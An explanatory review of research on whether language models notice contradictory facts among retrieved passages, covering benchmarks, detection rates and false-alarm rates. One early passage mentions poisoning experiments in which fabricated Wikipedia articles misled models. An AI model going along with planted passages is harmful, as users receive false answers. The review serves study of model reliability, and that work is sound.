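# Do Language Models Notice Contradictory Facts in Their Context?

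## What counts as a contradiction between passages, and what does noticing it mean?

A language model is a program that writes text in response to other text. Everything it receives for one response makes up its context: the user's question, instructions, and any documents or tool results that the surrounding software adds. Sometimes the documents in one context state facts that cannot all be true. Take two paragraphs about an invented factory:

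> The Tarnholt factory makes compressors for commercial refrigerators. It had 1,284 employees in 2024 and ran two shifts a day.

> The Tarnholt factory makes compressors for commercial refrigerators. It had 1,248 employees in 2024 and ran two shifts a day.

Two digits are swapped, so the headcounts differ by 36 people, or 2.8%. Every other word is the same. Passages like these are near-identical, meaning they share almost all their wording and differ in one or a few details. A program that compares the two texts character by character finds the difference at once. Whether a language model finds it is less clear, and depends a good deal on what "finding" means.

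### How two versions of a fact reach one context

A model learns most of its facts in training, which is too expensive to repeat whenever the world changes. In the slides for their talk *Conflict Blindness*, Kurfalı and Östling mention a reported cost of more than $100 million to train GPT-4. Many systems therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system fetches passages relevant to the question and places them in the context for the model to answer from. A search for Tarnholt's headcount would probably fetch both paragraphs, since they match the question equally well.

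Both figures could exist for several reasons. The owner may have corrected its figure while the old page stayed online. Someone may have mistyped the number while copying it, or changed it on purpose, or two sources may have counted differently. News stories alone are revised often. NewsEdits, a collection that Kurfalı and Östling cite, holds 4.6 million versions of 1.2 million articles.

A passage with a false detail is a corrupted passage, whatever the cause. It is also a poisoned passage if somebody placed or altered it to change the model's answer. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes a poisoning experiment in which researchers mixed fabricated versions of Wikipedia articles with the real ones. The models were susceptible to the fakes whether people or other models had written them.

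### Conflict with memory is a different problem

Xu and colleagues sort conflicts by where the two versions are found. In a conflict between passages (inter-context conflict), both versions are in the context, like the two headcounts. In a conflict with memory (context-memory conflict), a passage contradicts something the model learned in training, as when a document names Berlin as the capital of France. A third category covers models that, because of their training, have different answers to the same question when it is worded differently. Other taxonomies exist, including those in the CONFLICTS and ContextConflict studies, but *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) still adopts the survey's division unchanged.

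Most research has been on conflicts between a passage and the model's memory. One reason its results may not carry over to conflicts between passages is that a conflict with memory exists only if the model already knows the fact. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) began with 150 exam questions and kept the 86 that all five of its models could answer at least 80% of the time without any document. No model knows anything about Tarnholt, so it can notice the conflict only by comparing the two paragraphs, and an experiment on remembered facts does not test that comparison. Kurfalı and Östling isolate it by asking about invented places such as Xaltruvia, where memory is no help.

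Results on how often models rely on memory also depend on the set-up. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares some older experiments. In one from 2021, researchers swapped a name in a single passage, and models kept their memorised answer 47% of the time. In another, from 2022, the context held 50 to 100 passages, and models kept their memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time. Because the rate varies so much with the number of passages, it is a poor guide to what happens when passages contradict each other.

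Xu and colleagues report that models facing contradictory passages tend to favour the one that agrees with what they already know. This is evidence about which passage a model picks, but much weaker evidence about whether it noticed that the passages conflicted.

### When two different numbers contradict each other

Strictly, two statements contradict each other only if they cannot both be true. The factory paragraphs do not quite meet this standard, because a factory can have 1,284 employees in January and 1,248 in December. People apply a looser standard, and treat statements as contradictory when it is very unlikely that both are true. *Representing Meaning with a Combination of Logical and Distributional Models* (2015) discusses the pair "An ogre does not snore" and "An ogre snores", which are compatible if there are two ogres. The people who labelled such pairs for a dataset assumed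 a single ogre and marked a contradiction. Readers have reason to make a similar assumption about the factory paragraphs, since the identical wording suggests that both report the same count.

Recent evaluation guidelines state the assumption explicitly. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which looks for contradictions inside a model's own answer, counts two claims as contradictory only if they concern the same object and use the same conditions, time and measurement convention. *TVIR* (2026) has a similar rule for AI-written research reports. It treats two different values for one quantity as a contradiction unless the report mentions something that explains the difference, such as a different subsample or date.

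So a second figure for Tarnholt may not contradict the first. "About 1,300 employees" is 1,284 after rounding. A count from 2023 is for a different date. Both 1,284 and 1,248 can be right if the first is the number of people and the second is the number of full-time equivalents (a unit in which two half-time workers count as one), or if one count leaves out agency staff. There might also be two factories called Tarnholt.

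Studies differ in what they count as a contradiction. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026) uses a definition close to the ones above, but its example of a conflict pairs a claim that a policy "would reduce household costs" with a claim that it "could increase costs for some households". Both could be true if costs fell for most households and rose for a few. Human annotators who checked a sample of this benchmark's labels agreed least often about conflicts, at 83.2%. Scores from benchmarks with different standards are therefore hard to compare, and part of any model's apparent error is disagreement about the labels.

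Most automatic methods use natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. The first factory paragraph entails that Tarnholt had more than 1,200 employees in 2024, contradicts "Tarnholt had 1,248 employees in 2024", and is neutral on whether the factory makes a profit. When there are many documents, these methods test one claim at a time. *ConflictScore* (2026) counts a claim as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

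### Contradictions that nobody planted

Many experiments create contradictions by editing a true text, but Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) looked for existing ones in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. They split Wikipedia's text into atomic facts, which are short statements that a reader can check individually. They define a fact *f* from a corpus *C* as inconsistent if *C* contains some set of documents *E* that refutes it, written NLI(*E*, *f*) = Refutes, where NLI stands for natural language inference.

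They built CLAIRE, an agent (a language model that chooses its own next step), to find such facts. It alternates between searching Wikipedia and evaluating the results. It can also distinguish people or places with similar names, or request an explanation of a technical term. It then gives each fact an inconsistency score between 0 and 1.

Three measures describe how well such a detector works. Suppose a model reads 100 pairs of paragraphs about factories, and 10 of the pairs have conflicting headcounts. The model flags 12 pairs, 8 of them correctly. Recall is the share of real conflicts it flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, 8 of 12, or about 67%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean pairs it wrongly flags, 4 of 90, or about 4%.

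Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts from a random sample of Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of those, a precision of 52%. Precision was this low even though CLAIRE wrongly flagged only about 3% of the consistent facts. Real contradictions are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate produces nearly as many false flags as correct ones. The study estimates that 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts (plus or minus 1.7 points, at 99% confidence) contradict something else in Wikipedia. This is a lower bound, because nobody searched by hand for contradictions CLAIRE had missed, so its recall is unknown.

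The team also built WikiCollide, a test set of 955 facts with human labels. Of these, 34.7% are inconsistent, far above the natural rate, because an earlier filter had favoured suspicious facts. Numerical discrepancies make up 54.7% of the inconsistencies, and 23.0% of all the inconsistencies are off by a single unit, often a year. These shares reflect what the filter and the annotators could find, which may not match what Wikipedia contains.

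CLAIRE reached an AUROC of 75.1% on the test portion. AUROC is the chance that a system scores a random inconsistent fact above a random consistent one, so guessing gives 50%. Two simpler systems that searched once and then judged the results reached 73.0% and 72.2%. All three ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may well do better. The task is harder than the factory case in one respect, because the system has to find the other passage before comparing the two.

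All the systems often confused different things with the same name. For example, one fact in WikiCollide gives Jonathan Browning's birth year as 1859, while another article gives 1805 for a gunmaker of the same name, who was his father. CLAIRE also wrongly flagged figures that differed only by rounding and undated facts from different periods. In a trial, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than without it, but one complained about how often it was wrong.

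Whether two numbers contradict each other depends on how precise each is meant to be, so the size of the gap does not settle the question. Wikipedia converts the New York subway's 1904 fare of 5 cents into 2023 money as $2 in one article and $1.70 in another. The annotators did not count this 15% gap as an inconsistency, because the larger figure may be rounded. Under the guidelines, populations of 4.8 million and 5 million, about 4% apart, may or may not be inconsistent, depending on whether one accepts rounding. The factory's headcounts of 1,284 and 1,248 are closer together than either pair, but ordinary rounding cannot explain the difference.

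Some contradictions, however, can only be found by inference. The article on Oscar Niemeyer gives the age of his fellow architect Lúcio Costa as 29 in 1936. Costa's own article doesn't state his age that year, but it gives a birth date in February 1902, which makes him 34.

### Five things that "noticing" can mean

A study of whether models notice contradictions may have measured any of five behaviours. Detection on request means finding a contradiction after being told to look for one. Locating means identifying the sentences that conflict. Unprompted disclosure means telling the user about a contradiction during another task, without being asked. Choosing a side means answering with one of the conflicting versions, and choosing the right side means answering with the true one.

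If a user asks whether the two factory paragraphs contradict each other, a plain "yes" counts as detection. If the model then explains that they disagree about the number of shifts, it has not located the conflict. The "yes" is a self-assessment, which is the model's own report on its input or its answer. A confidence rating is also a self-assessment.

Now suppose the user asks only how many people worked at Tarnholt in 2024, and the payroll records, which the model cannot see, show 1,248.

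| Reply | Discloses the conflict | Chooses a side | Chooses the right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,284 | no | yes | no |
| 1,248 | no | yes | yes |
| Roughly 1,270 | no | no | no |
| The paragraphs disagree: 1,284 or 1,248 | yes | no | no |
| Probably 1,284, though one paragraph has 1,248 | yes | yes | no |

Only the second reply would count as correct under an accuracy score, though it leaves the user unaware that half the evidence supported a different answer. Kurfalı and Östling call it conflict blindness when a model gives a single answer without revealing the incompatible evidence. They distinguish this from hallucination, where nothing in the context supports the answer, whereas here one paragraph supports "1,284" and another supports "1,248".

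Experiments confirm that a model can be good at one of these behaviours and weak at another. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023) found that models were good at recognising that a conflict existed but much weaker at pinpointing it. Hossain and Karmaker found the same gap in newer models, which they scored by F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either one is low. The strongest model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 87% when asked whether two given clauses conflict, but 49% when it had to extract the conflicting pairs from two full texts. For most of the benchmark, they had removed nearly identical pairs of texts, so these figures do not carry over directly to cases like Tarnholt.

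Detecting a conflict when asked also differs from disclosing it unprompted. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), models acknowledged an incompatibility in 72% of responses when asked about it directly and in 22% when they were just doing the task. Those conflicts were between instructions, so the gap for facts could be larger or smaller. *Who's Who* (2024) tested factual conflicts by giving models several conflicting passages without warning. The models generally did better on questions with many conflicting answers than on those with few. A single discrepancy, like the one in the factory paragraphs, may therefore be harder to handle.

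Disclosing a conflict does not guarantee a good choice either. When Luo and colleagues studied conflicts between a document and a model's memory, models that flagged the conflict usually kept the correct answer, but some still adopted the document's false claim. The paper calls this flagged adoption, as opposed to silent adoption, where the model follows the document without comment.

Deciding which passage is right also depends on information that the passages may not contain. Neither factory paragraph shows which headcount is true. Models then rely on other cues, and Xu and colleagues report that they lean towards the answer that more documents support. If the search returned three copies of the paragraph with 1,284 and one with 1,248, a model would tend to choose the wrong number.

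## How well do models find contradictions when told to look for them?

Detecting contradictions on request is the simplest of these behaviours to test. Researchers plant a contradiction in a text, ask a model whether there is one, and compare the answer with what they planted. Even so, in published results, models find anywhere from almost none of the contradictions to more than 90% of them. Models improved over the period, but much of the variation comes from differences between the tasks.

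### Contradictions inside one document

*ContraDoc* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, first released as a preprint in 2023) tested models on single documents that contradict themselves. A language model picked out a statement in each news report, Wikipedia article or story and wrote a contradictory version, which either replaced the original or was added alongside it. People then checked the results. The final dataset has 449 contradictory documents and 445 similar ones without contradictions. In one news report, surgeons operate on 12 people to move six kidneys from donors to recipients, but further down the hospital plans a reception for "all 10 patients".

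The first task was a yes-or-no question about whether the document contradicted itself. GPT-4 found 8% of the contradictory documents, and the older GPT-3.5 found 0.2%, which is one document. Both models answered "no" for nearly every document. When Li and colleagues also asked for the conflicting sentences, GPT-4 found 39% of the same contradictory documents and wrongly flagged 5.5% of the clean ones. When it correctly answered "yes", it usually picked out the right sentences.

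Meta's Llama 2 had a recall of 95% on this second task, far above GPT-4's, but it also flagged 98% of the documents without contradictions. It located the contradiction in only 14.5% of the cases it got right.

In a third task, the researchers told the models that the document contained a contradiction and asked for the five most suspicious sentences. GPT-4's five included the contradictory sentence 70% of the time, compared with 16% for random picks. Without being told, it had both flagged and located only 36% of the contradictions. Some of that difference is due to the looser limit of five sentences, but GPT-4 could evidently locate many contradictions that it did not report.

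Changed numbers and simple negations were the easiest contradictions to find, and contradictions of opinion or mood were the hardest. But only 65 of the documents had a numerical contradiction, and changing a surgeon's number of patients from 12 to 10 is a larger change than swapping two digits in a headcount.

*Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) repeated the test with models from 2024. GPT-4o found 79% of the contradictory documents but wrongly flagged 30% of the clean ones. Its recall was double GPT-4's, and its false-alarm rate was more than five times as high. The gap between the two rates, a rough guide to how well a model tells contradictory documents from clean ones, grew from about 33 points to 49. This is an improvement, but a smaller one than the recall figures suggest. The two studies also used different prompts, which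 may account for some of the improvement.

### Checking a whole set of retrieved documents

Checking 20 retrieved documents for contradictions one pair at a time takes 190 comparisons. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, considered this too slow and expensive. They tested whether a model could instead act as a "context validator", which reads all the documents at once and reports any contradictions.

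The contradictions were of three types: self-contradictions within one document, pair contradictions between two, and conditional contradictions, which need three. In an example of the conditional type, one document has the Smith family holidaying in the tropics every winter, and another has them skiing every winter. Both can be true, but not if the family takes only one holiday a year, as a third document states.

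Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, generated the first two types by taking a sentence from a real document, reversing its meaning and continuing it into a paragraph. In one pair, the first document describes Apple Remote Desktop as a Macintosh program produced by Apple. The second denies this but then describes the program as software developed by Apple, so it nearly contradicts itself. For conditional contradictions, the model wrote all three documents from scratch. The dataset has 1,167 document sets with contradictions and 700 without.

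The researchers tested two Claude 3 models and two Llama models on three tasks:

- **Detect.** The model answers yes or no. Claude 3 Sonnet found 30% of the contradictory sets with a plain question and 57% when told to think step by step. The same instruction had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B, whose recall fell from 54% to 20%. Both models rarely flagged clean sets, with false-alarm rates between 0.4% and 8%, calculated from the published precision and recall.
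- **Classify.** The model knows that there is a contradiction and names its type. The best accuracy was 40%. Always answering "self-contradiction" would have scored 42%, because that was the most common type.
- **Locate.** The model names the conflicting documents. The score is the number of documents correctly named divided by the number that are either named or should have been. If documents 2 and 5 conflict and the model names 2 and 7, it scores one third. The best average was 0.62, or 0.73 when the model already knew the type of contradiction.

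Pair contradictions were the easiest to detect. Llama 3.3 70B found 89% of them with the plain question, while no model found more than 46% of the self-contradictions. Gokul and colleagues suggest that models are better at comparing separate documents than at checking one document for consistency. This is fairly encouraging for retrieval, since two versions of a fact will often appear in separate passages.

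The contradictions also varied in importance. In some documents the generating model had reversed the most important sentence, and in others the least important. Nearly all the models did better on important sentences. A headcount is seldom the most important fact in a description of a factory, so a model might miss a conflict like Tarnholt's more often than the average scores suggest.

The position of the conflicting documents mattered less. Most models scored about the same or slightly higher when the documents were far apart in the list rather than close together. Claude 3 Sonnet showed the largest effect. With the plain question, it scored 18.8 points higher when the documents were far apart, but with step-by-step thinking the difference shrank to 0.7 points.

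Longer conflicting passages were slightly harder to detect. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 62% when the added text had at most 50 words to 53% when it had 151 to 200. The extra words may have obscured the contradiction, because the model that wrote them only had to continue from the false sentence and did not have to repeat the contradiction.

The labels for conditional contradictions are doubtful. When two annotators checked a sample, they found a conflict in 84 of 100 self-contradictions and pair contradictions, but in only 17 of 40 conditional ones. In one of the paper's examples of a conditional contradiction, the first two documents are identical, so no third document could make them contradict each other. Some of the models' answers counted as misses on this type were therefore probably correct.

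### How MAGIC builds harder conflicts

In most of these examples, a reader can see the contradiction by putting two sentences side by side. Lee, Lee and Kim (2025), in *MAGIC*, wanted conflicts that also require some reasoning, and built them from a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as two things and the relation between them, such as (Moscow, contains, Staroye Kryukovo District). Their source, Wikidata5M, has about 20 million such facts. They built each test item in three steps:

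1. Software picks a fact and follows its links to related facts, collecting at most 15.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini replaces the first fact with one or more facts that contradict it. Researchers throw out trivial or incoherent results.
3. GPT-4o-mini turns the original facts into one paragraph and the altered facts into another, and a Claude model checks both.

The two paragraphs therefore agree on most things. In a single-step conflict, one paragraph says that the territory of Hastings, New Brunswick, overlaps Kings County, and the other denies it. In a multi-step conflict, one paragraph places Staroye Kryukovo District in Moscow, while the other says the district is in Odintsovo, which borders Moscow. To notice the contradiction, a reader has to infer that a district inside a neighbouring place is not in Moscow.

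Lee and colleagues gave five models the 1,080 pairs of paragraphs and asked them to list any conflicts, with the sentences involved. Each model tried three times. A conflict counted as identified only if the model noticed it on every attempt, and as located only if the model correctly pinpointed every conflict in the pair. The averages for the five models were:

| Conflicts in the pair | Identified, single-step | Identified, multi-step | All located, single-step | All located, multi-step |
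|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 46% | 63% | 33% |
| 2 | 76% | 59% | 49% | 29% |
| 3 | 86% | 66% | 48% | 25% |
| 4 | 88% | 69% | 42% | 15% |

Extra reasoning steps made every task harder. Extra conflicts made it easier for models to tell that a context contained a contradiction, because finding any one was enough, but harder to locate them all.

Models noticed a single-step conflict 71% of the time and at least one of two such conflicts 76% of the time. If they had noticed each conflict independently, the second figure would have been about 92%. The rows use different paragraphs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models tend to notice both conflicts in a pair or miss both.

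In MAGIC pairs with only one conflict, the reasoning model o1 identified 87% of single-step conflicts but just 36% of multi-step ones. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, identified 86% and 71% respectively. Lee and colleagues noticed that o1 often answered "no conflict" when a case was ambiguous. This could reflect a weakness in o1 or a stricter standard for what counts as a contradiction. MAGIC cannot distinguish between these explanations because every item contains a conflict, so "no conflict" is never the correct answer.

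Some items may not contain a conflict, because about 5% of the 167 generated texts that people inspected did not express the intended fact. Three people who each tried 20 items identified 92.5% of the conflicts and located 83.3%, well above the average model, but this was a very small trial.

### One claim at a time, or two whole texts

Two studies from 2026 report very different results. *ConflictScore* reports accuracy above 90% on its test set, ConflictBench, which combines several older datasets. Each item is a claim with a few documents. The model reads one document at a time and labels it as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. Software then checks whether the labels include both support and contradiction. For a claim about when the University of Warsaw was founded, one document might give the true year, 1816, and another might give a false year that somebody put in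 its place.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, found 90% of the 1,280 conflicts and wrongly flagged 2% of the 1,013 clean items. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each found 90% or slightly more of the conflicts and wrongly flagged 4% and 5% of the clean items, respectively. The true accuracy may be higher, since 28 of 50 apparent errors that the researchers examined came from wrong or outdated labels, but they did not check the items where the model and the label agreed.

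However, about nine in ten of the clean items are easy, because they consist of a claim, one document that supports it and two random documents about something else. The other 79 come from a dataset of web pages on disputed questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. On those, the false-alarm rates were 16% for Gemini, 14% for GPT-5.4-mini and 29% for Claude. Retrieved passages are usually about the same subject, so these rates are probably a better guide to how the method would work in practice, although 79 items is a small sample.

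Hossain and Karmaker gave models whole texts without a specific claim to check. Their benchmark has 22,558 pairs of texts, including reviews of the same scientific paper and news reports of the same event. To find conflicts that nobody had planted, two language models proposed pairs of conflicting clauses, such as the two statements about household costs mentioned earlier, and three models voted on which to keep.

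Besides asking models to recognise a given pair and to extract pairs from the full texts, they tried a task in between. In this one the model received all the relevant clauses from both texts and had to match those that conflicted. The scores are F1, in percent:

| Model | Recognise a given pair | Match the relevant clauses | Extract from full texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 87 | 75 | 49 |
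| Phi-4-14B | 87 | 79 | 30 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 75 | 47 | 19 |
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 59 | 45 | 1 |

Phi-4 and Gemma recognise conflicts equally well, but Gemma is much better at finding them, so most of the difficulty is in the search. On average, a pair of texts has about 30 relevant clauses in one text and 29 in the other. Only about two of the roughly 865 possible combinations are conflicts. A model that judged each combination separately, with a false-alarm rate of 4%, would report about 35 false conflicts alongside the two real ones.

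Similarity in wording can narrow the search for a contradiction but often doesn't pinpoint it. Hossain and Karmaker used a separate program to rank the sentences in one text by their similarity to a sentence in the other. The conflicting sentence ranked first 37% of the time and in the top five 80% of the time. The ranking should work much better for near-identical passages, since the conflicting sentences share almost every word.

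Models also get better at finding contradictions when they are trained on examples of the task. After this training, Qwen-3-8B scored 51% on extracting conflicts, slightly above the Gemma model, which is about four times its size but wasn't trained on the task.

### Why the scores differ so much

The amount of searching is the clearest explanation, because Hossain and Karmaker varied it while keeping the models the same. *ConflictScore* also supports this explanation. Its method reads each document separately, and the paper warns that showing a model all the documents at once is faster but often less accurate, because models tend to merge or overlook contradictory details.

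Supplying a claim to check also reduces the work. Given the claim "Tarnholt had 1,284 employees in 2024", a model only has to check each paragraph for a headcount. Without it, the model must also compare what the factory makes, how many shifts it runs and anything else the paragraphs mention. A user who already suspects the headcount can supply that claim, but one who wants to know whether anything is wrong with the retrieved text must either break it down into claims first or have the model search without one.

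Models also score better when the text is certain to contain a conflict. In *ContraDoc*, GPT-4 did better when it was told that there was a contradiction to find. In MAGIC, every pair contains a conflict, so a model isn't penalized for flagging all of them.

The age of the models matters, but the published tests do not show how much. *ContraDoc* first tested models from 2023, while Gokul and colleagues and Lee and colleagues mostly tested models from 2024. *ConflictScore* used much newer models, but on an easier task. Gemma's 49% shows that newer models have not solved the harder task. However, Hossain and Karmaker tested only open models with up to 35 billion parameters, and they switched off the models' built-in reasoning after a pilot in which it lengthened the output without improving it. It is still unknown how well the strongest current models would do on full texts.

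A model's score depends on the prompt, and the wording can matter more than the choice of model. Asking for evidence raised GPT-4's recall from 8% to 39%, while the instruction "think step by step" cut Llama 3.3 70B's recall by more than half. In MAGIC, asking for a list of conflicts worked better than asking a yes-or-no question for both models that Lee and colleagues compared.

Finally, planted contradictions may not resemble real ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted peer review, people examined 50 contradictions that GPT-4.1 had written into scientific papers and judged that 34% did not flow naturally. ConflictBench includes a passage that places Brownsea Island "in Christine Ohuruogu", because a program had replaced a place name with a person's name. Gemini missed the Brownsea Island contradiction, but oddities like these could make planted contradictions easier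 to find.

Real contradictions are not necessarily harder to find, however. Lee and colleagues also tested their five models on WikiContradict, a collection of conflicts from Wikipedia. The models identified 70% on average, compared with 75% on ECON, an artificial dataset, and 65% on MAGIC.

### Why recall needs a false-alarm rate

A program that answers "yes" every time has a recall of 100%. Llama 2 came close to this in *ContraDoc*, and a newer model did much the same in a test on contracts. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to introduce flaws into more than 7,500 contracts. Some flaws broke a law, and others contradicted another part of the same contract. In an example from the instructions for creating the flaws, one section requires the company to keep data for five years and another requires it to delete the data within two.

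They then gave four models original and altered contracts and asked whether each contained any discrepancies. On one large group of commercial contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 90% of those with planted inconsistencies between sections. Its precision was only 48%, which implies that it also flagged about 95% of the unaltered contracts. Some of those flags may have been justified, because real contracts contain vague terms and mismatched clauses of their own, and the labels cover only the planted flaws. But since the model flagged unaltered contracts slightly more often than altered ones, the 90% is not evidence that it noticed what had changed.

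The table compares the main tests. The false-alarm rates for *ContraDoc*'s original run, the context-validator study and CLAUSE are calculated from other figures in those papers.

| Test | Model | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ContraDoc*, verdict with evidence | GPT-4 | 39% | 5.5% |
| *ContraDoc*, 2026 repeat | GPT-4o | 79% | 30% |
| Context validators, step by step | Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 5% |
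| CLAUSE, inconsistencies within contracts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 95% |
| MAGIC | GPT-4o-mini | 84% | no clean items |
| ConflictBench, all items | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90% | 2% |
| ConflictBench, disputed questions only | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94% | 16% |

Hossain and Karmaker's extraction test is missing because they report F1, which does penalise false conflicts. But they excluded pairs of texts with no conflict, so their scores do not show what a model does with such pairs.

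The same model's detection and false-alarm rates can vary with the system around it. *TWIST* (2026) tests whether systems catch contradictions in what a user has told them over time. As part of one memory system, GPT-4o caught 42% of the contradictions, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. With a simple search over past conversations, it caught 97%, but the false-alarm rate was 43%. When it read the whole history, it caught 95%, with a false-alarm rate of 63%. The prompts differed too, so they may also have contributed to the differences, along with how the model received the history.

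*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports a similar result for a related task, checking whether a court case supports the statement that cites it. A stronger prompt increased both the number of wrong citations caught and the number of false alarms.

False alarms matter most when real conflicts are rare, as they are in Wikipedia. If a system retrieved 1,000 sets of passages and 50 contained a contradiction, then with GPT-4o's rates from the *ContraDoc* repeat it would catch 39 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 280 clean sets, so only one warning in eight would be right. With Gemini 3.5 Flash's rates for all of ConflictBench, it would catch 45 and wrongly flag about 22, so two thirds of the warnings would be right. With the same model's rates for disputed questions, recall would be nearly the same, at 47 of the 50, but it would wrongly flag about 156 clean sets, and fewer than a quarter of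 the warnings would be right.

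## Are small numerical differences in near-identical passages harder to notice?

Gokul and colleagues call conflicting numbers a "straightforward" kind of contradiction, unlike logical inconsistencies that take some reasoning to find. The conflict in the Tarnholt paragraphs may be less straightforward. Their headcounts, 1,284 and 1,248, differ by only 2.8%, and every other word is the same. A model could miss the conflict because the gap is small or because the matching text makes it harder to spot. The matching text could also help by making the one difference stand out.

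An experiment would have to vary the size of the numerical difference and the wording independently to tell these possibilities apart. No published experiment seems to have done this with two passages in the same context, so the available evidence is indirect and comes from related tasks.

### Small gaps between a claim and its evidence

The closest tests of whether the size of a numerical difference matters come from fact-checking. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) took real claims that contained numbers, each paired with a text giving the evidence, and changed the number in the claim. The model read the altered claim and the evidence, then answered "true" or "false". A model that compares the numbers should answer "false" if the claim was true before the change.

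Three of their six kinds of alteration are relevant here. The first raised the number by 10% and spelt it out in words. The second multiplied it by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5, rounded the result and put "about" in front. The third replaced it with a random number of the same length, so 100,000 might become 423,823. The table shows how often some of the models rejected the altered claims, and how often they wrongly rejected unaltered true claims.

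| Model | Raised by 10%, in words | "About", 40–50% off | Random number | Unaltered true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 94% | 89% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 95% | 97% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 89% | 91% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 88% | 91% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59% | 78% | 85% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 56% | 89% | 89% | 18% |

The full comparison has eleven entries because Aarnes and Setty ran some models both with and without built-in reasoning. All eleven did worst on claims with the 10% change, rejecting 73% of them on average, compared with 87% of the "about" claims and 88% of the claims with random numbers.

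Gap size may not explain this result, because the 10% change was also the only one of the three written in words. A model that has trouble comparing "one thousand four hundred and twelve" with "1,284" may simply accept the claim. GPT-4o-mini's answers fit that explanation. It accepted 93% of the claims when the researchers spelt out the correct number, up from 85% with the original digits. The model still accepted 43% when they both spelt out the number and raised it.

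It is also unclear whether the change was always 10%. The appendix gives that figure, but examples elsewhere in the paper change 12 to "fifteen" and 5,000,000 dollars to "fifty million dollars". In the paper's illustration, the model accepts the fifty million, which is ten times the original amount, so small differences can't fully explain errors like this.

In a follow-up study, *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) measured the effect of gap size more directly by grouping claims according to how much the number had been changed. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave the right verdict on 88.0% of claims when the change was at most 10%, and on 96.7% when it was over 100%. However, the groups include claims that were already false before the change. A model could reject those for other reasons, so the comparison may understate the effect.

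The effect also seems weaker in stronger models. In the follow-up, Qwen3-8B rejected 70% of claims with a wrong number in words and 87% of those with a random number, a 17-point gap. For GPT-5.4 Pro, a much more capable model from OpenAI, the gap was 4 points (86% and 90%).

The same study shows that training can make a model ignore numbers almost completely. After training on ordinary claims, Qwen3-8B accepted 96% of true claims but rejected only 7% of claims with a wrong number written in words and 12.5% of those with a random number, so a larger change barely helped. It had presumably learned to accept any claim whose wording fitted the evidence. When the researchers added altered claims to the training, the model rejected 96% to 100% of such claims in every category.

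This is one reason to expect matching text to hide a changed number, but the researchers didn't test that idea by varying how closely the claims matched the evidence. They also report that training on altered numbers helps when the changes are in the evidence, which they tested with VitaminC, a dataset that draws on Wikipedia revisions. Each VitaminC item pairs a claim with one version of the evidence, so the model doesn't have to compare two versions with each other.

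### Seeing a difference and dismissing it

A model can also detect a small difference but treat it as unimportant. In *NumPert*, a model treated the difference between $330,000 in a claim and $300,000 in the evidence as a minor discrepancy. When the prompt also included examples of altered claims, the model treated the same difference as a significant mismatch and rejected the claim.

However, the examples made models stricter in general. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B rejected 90% of claims with a wrong number in words, up from 78% without the examples. But it also wrongly rejected 22% of claims with the correct number in words, up from 15%. For correctly rounded numbers, such as "about 1000 dollars" for 1,025, wrong rejections rose from 21% to 38%. Some of the extra detections therefore came from a lower tolerance for any difference, not from better comparison.

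Even without the examples, some models often rejected correctly rounded figures. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning off, rejected 95% of the claims with a wrong "about" figure but also 39% of those with a correct one.

No fixed tolerance works for both rounded and exact numbers. A model that ignored differences below 2% would correctly treat "about 1,300" as consistent with 1,284, but it would miss the contradiction between exact counts of 1,284 and 1,283 for the same day. A model that flagged every difference would catch that contradiction but also wrongly flag the rounded figure.

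### Larger errors look less plausible

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested numerical errors of different sizes, but the errors conflicted with the model's memory rather than with another passage. They collected 1,294 questions, each with a document that answered it. For questions about drug doses, sports records and news, they multiplied the number in the document by ten different factors, from 0.1 to 10. They recorded whether the model gave the document's false value or kept the answer it had given without any document.

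The further the document's value was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for treating agitation. The correct document gave 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It answered 45 mg when the document gave that value, but 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

This shows that gap size can matter, probably because a dose of 300 mg is suspicious to anyone who knows roughly how much of the drug people take. That reason would not apply to Tarnholt, since a model that has never heard of the factory has no reason to doubt that it has 12,840 employees. When two passages describe an unfamiliar subject, both numbers can be plausible however far apart they are.

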